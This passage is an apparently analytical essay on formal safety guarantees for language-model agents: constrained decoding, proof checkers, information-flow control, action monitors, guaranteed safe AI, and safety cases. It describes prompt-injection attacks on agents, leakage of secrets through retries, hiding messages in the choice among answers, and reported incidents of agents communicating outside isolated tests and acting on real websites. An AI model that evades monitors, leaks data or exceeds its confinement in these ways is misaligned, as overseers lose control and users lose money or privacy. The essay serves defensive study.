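Masking tokens also distorts the model's probabilities. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which the string 00000 gets a probability of 1/2 when it should have 1/17. These figures follow if a model picks five binary digits at random and the rule allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Before masking, the 17 permitted strings were equally likely. But the parser permits either first digit, so half of all replies start with 0, and every digit after that must also be 0. A hard rule can therefore make a model produce replies it would rarely have chosen.

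Some rules depend on facts that change while the model writes. An ordinary grammar for database queries accepts any well-formed column name, even if the database has no such column. In *Decode-Time Grammars*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) restrict the model to names that exist at that point in the text. In one of their programs, the ordinary grammar allowed 32,451 tokens at the start of a variable name, and a small model invented a variable. Their method allowed only variables the program had already declared. The share of database queries returning the right result rose from 76% to 100%, while text generation was 10.6–17.8% slower than with an ordinary grammar. A developer could use the same idea to limit the payee in a payment request to suppliers on file.

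The model can still choose the wrong supplier. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents into JSON. GPT-5.4 met the required format 99.3% of the time but got every value right in only 46.9% of records. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the answer key had "American". *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a format constraint did not change the accuracy of two models that already produced valid tool calls. On complicated formats, a constraint can reduce accuracy, possibly because the model can no longer skip a field it cannot fill, as *ExtractBench* suggests.

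### Accepting only outputs that carry a proof

A developer can also require the model to prove that its output is correct. The model might write a program and a proof that it meets a specification, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts the program only if every step of the proof follows. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of Dalrymple's, calls this kind of checker a gatekeeper in a comment on Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Finding a proof may take a powerful model a long time, but checking one is quick, and people don't have to trust whoever wrote it. Even a badly misaligned model could therefore produce a program that people have good reason to run.

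A guarantee covers only what the specification requires. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input.

A model could also hide a message in its choice among several correct answers. Ammann suggests requiring a second proof that the answer is the only correct one. The model can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Most programming tasks have many correct solutions, so developers would more often have to limit the number of choices instead.

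Ordinary prose has no formal specification to check it against, so Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, applies proofs to structured data derived from a model's output. A medical tool, for example, splits a recommendation into separate claims, and a model judges whether the retrieved documents support or contradict each one. The proof assistant Lean can then check that the total weight of the contradicted claims stays below a limit. The certificate holds only if the splitting and judging were done correctly, and it must list such assumptions by name. It also cannot contain "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept an unfinished proof.

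Koomullil tested the idea on an agent that worked with files, using Lean to check certain preconditions before each action. The Lean check blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of banned patterns, and it blocked none of the legitimate destructive actions. The remaining unsafe actions got through because the preconditions didn't cover them, even though the proofs contained no errors.

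### Tracking where data came from

A payment request can have the right format and respect every limit, yet come from a stranger's e-mail. Information-flow control deals with this by attaching labels to data and keeping them attached as the system uses it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built at Microsoft that uses two labels, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it. When FIDES combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

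Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the labels with a policy. Suppose an e-mail from a stranger contains an instruction to forward the user's mail. Once the model has read that e-mail, FIDES treats everything the model proposes as untrusted, so it blocks mail to outside addresses.

Applied this strictly, the rule would stop most useful work as soon as the agent opened a web page. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables and shows the main model only their names. If the agent needs information from the text, a second model without tools reads it, and constrained decoding limits its answer to a fixed format. An answer chosen from eight options can pass on at most three bits of information. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks and attacks on them. FIDES stopped every attack when given appropriate policies, but practical attacks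 succeeded when the policy checks were switched off.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a theorem in Lean about a small programming language for agents. If two inputs differ only in their untrusted parts, and the program always finishes, then the trusted parts of the output have exactly the same probabilities. If the program sometimes fails to finish, the probabilities can differ by at most the average of its chances of not finishing on the two inputs. With chances of 1% and 3%, for example, the difference is at most 2 percentage points. The theorem makes no assumption about how well the language model behaves, and it covers agents that write and run their own code.

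It assumes that the developer labelled each source correctly. Useful agents also need exceptions. For example, a user may ask an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, which requires using untrusted data in a payment. The language therefore has a command, "endorse", that relabels a chosen value as trusted. The agent Garby and colleagues built decides where to use "endorse" before it reads any untrusted data.

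In 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, two attacks succeeded, both on the same task. The user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels worked as designed, because the user's request amounted to trusting whoever wrote the file.

### Monitoring actions

A monitor inspects each action just before the system carries it out. Amer and colleagues treat its policy as a set of forbidden finite sequences of actions, each of which stays forbidden however it continues. An exact monitor stops every action that would complete a forbidden sequence and never stops a permitted one. Their Theorem 2 states:

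an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden action sequences is decidable.

If an algorithm can decide whether a sequence is forbidden, the monitor runs it on the record so far plus the proposed action. Conversely, anyone with an exact monitor can decide whether a sequence is forbidden by feeding the monitor the sequence's actions one at a time. The sequence is forbidden if the monitor stops any of them and permitted otherwise. Unlike the theorem on guards, this result does not assume a generator that can produce every string. If the set of forbidden sequences is undecidable, any monitor that stops all of them also cuts short infinitely many permitted ones.

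Suppose a company gives an agent a payment tool, and the policy is that payments must not exceed $10,000 in a day. The monitor keeps a running total T, which starts each day at 0, and allows a payment of x dollars only if

T + x ≤ 10,000.

The proof is by induction. T starts within the limit, each permitted payment leaves it within the limit, and a refused payment leaves it unchanged. The day's total therefore never exceeds $10,000, whatever the model requests or anyone types into its prompt.

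This monitor would have limited the damage from the earlier fraud, which used three invoices for $4,800 each. It would have let the first two payments through, bringing T to $9,600, and stopped the third, which would have raised T to $14,400. A second rule allowing payments only to account numbers on file would have stopped all three, provided the fraudster could not alter the file. That rule would also delay payments to any supplier who really has changed banks until an employee updates the file.

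A monitor that can only stop actions cannot enforce "pay every invoice by its due date", because it cannot make a payment happen. It also has trouble when the forbidden action is sending text, such as e-mailing someone a program that would delete their files. Like a guard that reads code, it would have to determine what the program would do when run, which is undecidable in general.

### Guaranteed safe AI

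The policies so far concern outputs and actions that a program can observe. In the proposal they call guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what those actions do to the world. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

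For a power grid, the world model might describe how voltages respond to switching, and the specification might set a safe range for those voltages. The verifier would check that a switching plan proposed by an AI system keeps every voltage within that range, without anyone needing to understand the system itself.

Ammann explains that the world model only has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that could happen, and perhaps more, so it does not have to predict exactly what will happen. For example, a model that gives only an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature is enough to prove that a part rated for 60 degrees will not overheat. For human behaviour, the world model can list a range of possibilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them.

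The calculation can also allow for mistakes in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a policy proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

At ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Ammann therefore suggests verifying over short periods. An advanced controller could run the system only while a simpler backup can still return it to a safe state.

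Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has adequate symbolic models of the dangers people worry about most. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission will fail, and the proof did not address the rest. Dickson thinks predicting how a new virus will affect people would require simulating a whole human body, with some 36 trillion cells, over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

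Ammann replies that proving a virus harmless is much easier than predicting an illness, because it is enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. Such a check would also reject some useful gene therapies, since an overapproximation usually rules out some safe cases. But it only tests whether a virus can enter a cell by itself, so it does not cover DNA that someone inserts directly, which Dickson also mentions. Omohundro makes a narrower and more convincing proposal, a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. Engineers could prove that the machine obeys the list without modelling the body, though biologists would still have to get the list right.

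In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, since someone must now show that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Making the assumptions explicit is useful, but it does not make them true. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that anyone can find overapproximations tight enough to be useful, and asks for a demonstration.

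Specifications can also leave out harms. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one reader imagines a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Proving that the program damages nothing elsewhere would take a description of everything it can reach, whereas proving that it is safe from attack takes a precise description of the program itself.

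Ammann responds by proposing to specify only which states a system must avoid, in fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. This advocate and the critics therefore largely agree about chatbots, the most familiar use of large language models.

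### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build guaranteed safe AI has been a £59 million programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The original plan, from early 2024, had three parts: tools for modelling and proof, AI systems trained to use those tools, and applications. ARIA hoped to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a gatekeeper.

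In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second part. Dalrymple, the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple also thought ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the teams competing for the main grant. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that grant to the tools.

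Ammann, now the programme's director, adds a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, its revised thesis of May 2026: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann wants fleets of AI agents to write and verify software, hardware and control systems to better protect society against attacks and accidents. The work starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections on which power grids and water systems depend. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency now funds teams to build verified security software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks the results. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

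Neither reason for the change is evidence that guaranteed safe AI cannot work. But the new programme mostly aims to prove things about what AI systems build, and it no longer aims to make gatekeepers a general condition for deploying powerful AI. A verified firewall is just as secure if a misaligned model wrote it, but the proof does not cover what that model does elsewhere. The new focus also avoids much of Dickson's objection, because engineers can describe a firewall's digital inputs and outputs exactly. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and that people will need better ways to check those.

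### Gaps in the boundary

A proof about a monitor protects people only if every relevant action passes through the monitor. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had communicated with one another, although their tests were supposed to be isolated. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. A guarantee that assumed these systems were confined would not have applied to them, even if its proof was sound.

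The boundary can also be complete but work differently from how the proof describes it. The proof for the payment monitor assumes that payments arrive one at a time. Suppose T is $4,800 and two requests for $4,800 arrive at the same time. Two copies of the monitor may each read T as $4,800, calculate a new total of $9,600 and approve the payment. The real total is then $14,400. To make the proof apply, the engineer has to lock the running total during each check.

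Garby and colleagues found similar gaps in CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks where data came from. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the program skips that branch, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value now reveals the secret. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop outside the part that tracks labels. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, depending on whether the policy blocks it, so 20 attempts could reveal a bank balance of up to about a million dollars.

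### What tighter limits cost

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues compared their own agent, Randori, with CaMeL. These are the results with the language model MiMo-v2.5:

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted in the harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 34 of 48 | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 141 of 141 |
| Randori without "endorse" | 26 of 48 | 141 of 141 |
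| Randori with "endorse" | 31 of 48 | 141 of 141 |

Attacks are harder to stop when the agent's plan could plausibly include the tool calls the attacker needs. Switching on CaMeL's checks stopped the last few attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Randori did better, although small differences may be due to chance because there were only 16 different tasks, each run three times. The perfect scores come from only 47 pairings of a task with an attack, so they are compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

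Part of the loss is unavoidable, because an agent that never reads the contents of its variables can complete only data-independent tasks. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of actions completes it whatever the data is. "Send this report to my manager" qualifies, but "do the tasks on my to-do list" does not, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do.

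Better design can recover some of the usefulness lost to enforcement. An agent that has read untrusted text may find that the policy now forbids every useful action, and most systems stop at that point. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that offers the agent permitted ways to continue. The system kept between 64.2% and 91% of its usefulness, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. Asking the user to approve each doubtful action also works for a while, but people who see many requests start approving them without reading them.

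How much generality an operator can reasonably give up depends on the job. A company that uses an agent to pay its regular suppliers loses little by limiting it to accounts on file. But someone who wants a general assistant to pay a friend using details from a web page has to let the page determine where the money goes. A rule based only on where data came from cannot distinguish the friend's real details from forged ones on the same page.

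## Keeping an assurance valid after deployment

If a company replaces its agent's language model, the proof that its payment program refuses transfers above $5,000 still holds, because the proof doesn't depend on the model. The old model's test results do not carry over to the new one. Many changes are less obvious than a replacement, and each kind of assurance survives a different set of them:

| Change | Proof from the weights | Test results | Proof about an outside monitor |
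|---|---|---|---|
| Other hardware or batch size | Holds if it allows for rounding | Hold approximately | Holds |
| Quantisation or fine-tuning | Void | Void | Holds |
| New system prompt | Holds if it covers all inputs | Void | Holds |
| New tool | Holds only for the model's text | Void | Void if the tool bypasses the monitor |
| Accumulated memory | Holds if it covers all inputs | Void | Holds |

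"Void" means that someone has to establish the claim again, not that the claim has become false. A proof over all of V^C still holds under a new system prompt because the prompt reaches the model as ordinary tokens, which the proof already covers.

### Rounding and batches

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each small number is lost in rounding, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. Servers process users' requests in batches, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore get different replies at different times, even if the sampler always picks the most probable token.

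In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In one example, the next word was more likely to be "know" than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was more likely by a hundredth of a percentage point in another, and the replies diverged from there. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations with 16-bit arithmetic, and zero with 32-bit arithmetic.

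The effect on refusals seems much smaller. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, found 63 apparent changes in behaviour between batch conditions, but manual review confirmed only 17, or about 0.16% of the full set. Across 15 models, 159 changes were from compliance to refusal and 81 were from refusal to compliance. A rate of 0.16% hardly matters for a claim that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, but it is far too high for a guarantee of at most one failure in a million.

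Operators can remove this source of variation. Of 55 previously observed changes in results, ordinary serving software reproduced 22, and a version that always adds numbers in the same order reproduced none. A proof can also allow for rounding. If the permitted token's score always leads by at least 0.5, and rounding moves each score by at most 0.01, the lead never falls below 0.48.

### Quantisation and fine-tuning

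Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 16 values, so it computes a different function from the original. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), Kadadekar found nine quantised copies of small models that refused 12 to 68 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the originals but wrote about as well or better, so a developer who checked only writing quality would have approved them all.

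Quantisation can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that Llama 3.2 3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8% at 4 bits. In a different test, Qwen2.5 3B had to continue a reply that began with a few compliant words, taken from a copy of the model altered to stop it refusing. Its share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Random weight changes of equal size had almost no effect on average, so the shifts came from the particular errors that rounding introduced. The number of bits therefore doesn't predict the result, and Kaya advises comparing every quantised copy with its original.

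Some servers also compress the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that 8-bit storage turned 0.9% of Gemma 2 9B's refusals into compliance, while 2-bit storage turned 91.8%.

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job, can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests even when the training data is harmless. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that researchers have reproduced this effect in several families of open models. Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning consistently improved safety in UltraMedical but reduced it in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) cites a more extreme result, in which training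 models on a narrow task such as writing insecure code led to broad misbehaviour in up to 50% of cases.

A single retest may not settle whether a fine-tuned model is still safe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning procedure produced surprisingly different safety scores. Renewing a proof may be easier for a small network with an automated verifier, since the developer can run the verifier on the new weights.

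### Prompts, tools and memory

Developers sometimes use the system prompt to correct a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the system prompt of its claude.ai app largely fixed this and some child-safety problems. Good test results with that prompt do not show that the same model will behave as well for a business that uses its own prompt.

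Memory changes the model's input more gradually. An AI assistant at a medical practice might store notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and months later copy them into a reply to another diabetic patient. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) let AI office assistants process thousands of harmless messages. After every 200 messages, they froze the memory and gave the assistant the same 40 requests. They counted a failure only if the same model without any memory handled the request safely.

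The failure rate rose to between 30% and 50% in two simulated offices with memory designs that searched the whole history, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% with one that favoured recent exchanges. The researchers had chosen requests that tended to cause failures, so ordinary use would produce lower rates, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend.

The software around the model mattered too. In a separate test with 20 programming tasks, GPT-5.4 exposed passwords or other credentials in at most two tasks on one agent platform and in six on another. The counts are small, but they are a reason to repeat tests when an agent gets new tools.

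### Whether systems drift into misalignment

Some researchers expect long-running agents to drift from their intended behaviour even if nobody changes them. *Agent Drift* (2026) argues that an agent's outputs enter its memory and influence later outputs, so small deviations can reinforce themselves. The agent may come to favour fluent conversation or finished tasks over accuracy and safety. The change can also be abrupt. In one experiment from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent that learned from its past cases behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed, so testing it over the first 50 rounds would not have revealed the problem.

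However, a model with fixed weights remains the same function M after a year of use. If an operator clears its memory and restores its original settings, it will behave as it did on the first day, apart from rounding differences. Failures may also increase because the inputs change, rather than because the agent accumulates memory. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues replayed the e-mails of an employee at Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, violations accumulated for agents with and without memory, because the e-mails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

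*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation that showed substantial divergence after about 1,000 interactions, a figure the survey treats as only an order of magnitude. The simulation modeled drift as random diffusion, so it assumed that divergence would be gradual. Random drift does not favor misalignment, but it can still do harm if most changes to a well-behaved system make it worse.

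The evidence supports drift through memory, which operators can measure and reverse, but is much weaker for a general tendency towards misaligned goals. A model that keeps training in use is riskier because clearing its memory does not undo changes to its weights. If a sound verifier has to approve each new version before it runs, every version that runs satisfies the policy. An operator therefore doesn't need a general procedure for predicting whether every self-modification will preserve safety, which Gumbau Mezquita is right to say cannot exist. The difficulty is again finding a sound verifier that approves useful models.

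### A safety case for a refund assistant

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They criticise safety cases for frontier AI because developers tend to write them after building a model, to justify its release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its risks at every stage of design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. A proper safety case starts with the design and stays in use until the system is retired.

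Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers and gives it a tool that issues refunds. The shop wants to show that wrongful refunds will be rare and that no attack will cost it more than $4,000. A short safety case might contain these claims:

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds never exceed $2,000 a day | Proved | The code of the refund program, which keeps a running total |
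| The assistant has no other way to give away money | Assumed | An engineer's review of its permissions |
| Staff stop an attack by the end of the day after it starts | Measured | Success in all 20 drills |
| At most 3 in 10,000 ordinary chats lead to a wrongful refund | Measured, at 95% confidence | None in 10,000 random chats |
| Future customers will resemble those in the sample | Assumed | Past sales records |
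| Attackers succeed in about 3% of attempts | Measured | 6 successes in 200 attempts by hired testers |

The first three claims together imply the $4,000 limit, since an attack can last at most two days. But only one of those claims has been proved, so the limit remains unproved. After twenty successful drills, staff could still be too slow in up to 14% of attacks, at 95% confidence.

If the shop installs a new version of the model, the measured rates for ordinary chats and for attacks no longer apply. The $4,000 limit still holds, because none of the claims behind it are about the model. If the shop adds a tool that issues gift vouchers, the proof about refunds is still correct, but the $4,000 limit fails because the assistant has another way to give away money. The measured rates would also stop applying if the shop gave the assistant a memory that carries over between chats, because the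 shop tested the assistant without one.

Keeping a safety case current takes a lot of work when the system changes often. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns of too much incoming evidence and too few tools for updating the argument automatically.

### Searching, updating and limiting damage

The practical advice drawn from Vassilev's theorem suits systems that keep changing, although the theorem does not show that every set of guardrails can be bypassed. As NIST describes it, the advice has three parts: testers constantly search for new hostile prompts, developers update the guardrails against the ones they find, and operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev argues that updates help because a prompt that got past the old guardrails may fail against the new ones.

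The aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. If finding a new exploit takes $5,000 of work and the refund shop can lose at most $4,000, a thief has no reason to try. But if ten shops use the same assistant, one exploit could bring in $40,000. Vassilev warns that an exploit found in one company's system soon turns up in others with the same weakness. Attackers who don't care about money may not be deterred.

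Each update can also cause new failures, so the developer has to test again. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, recommends automatically running a set of attack tests after every model update, prompt change or agent reconfiguration. Such tests catch the return of known failures but may miss new ones.

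An operator who follows this approach can promise to repair known failures quickly and, with a proved limit such as the $2,000 cap, to keep some losses small, but can't rule out unknown exploits. Repairing failures quickly doesn't help much if the first successful attack does irreversible damage, such as publishing customers' medical records.

### What developers and official bodies claimed in 2026

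Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose third version took effect on 24 February, has rules for publishing Risk Reports and having outsiders review them. These reports give ratings of risk, and the ratings have become less reassuring:

- In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk from misaligned autonomous actions "very low, but not fully negligible".
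- In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.
- In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment to low. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

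Neither these documents nor OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra claims a guarantee. The August report relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to secretly evade its oversight, because otherwise a lack of observed sabotage would be weak evidence of safety. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that, for an unreleased model called Model 2, Anthropic was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. NIST, relying on Vassilev's theorem, tells developers that they cannot have a guarantee against hostile prompts. It recommends continuous monitoring but doesn't require it.

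Outside reviewers have disputed even the more modest claims. Anthropic's February report rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as very low. METR concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that rating.

The reports also go out of date quickly. The report Anthropic published on 14 August covers events only up to 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers that gap long at the current pace of AI development.

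A safeguard can also stop working, or never start, without anyone noticing. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but they did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Any safety case that assumed the classifiers screened every chat would have been wrong during that period, even if they had performed well in tests.
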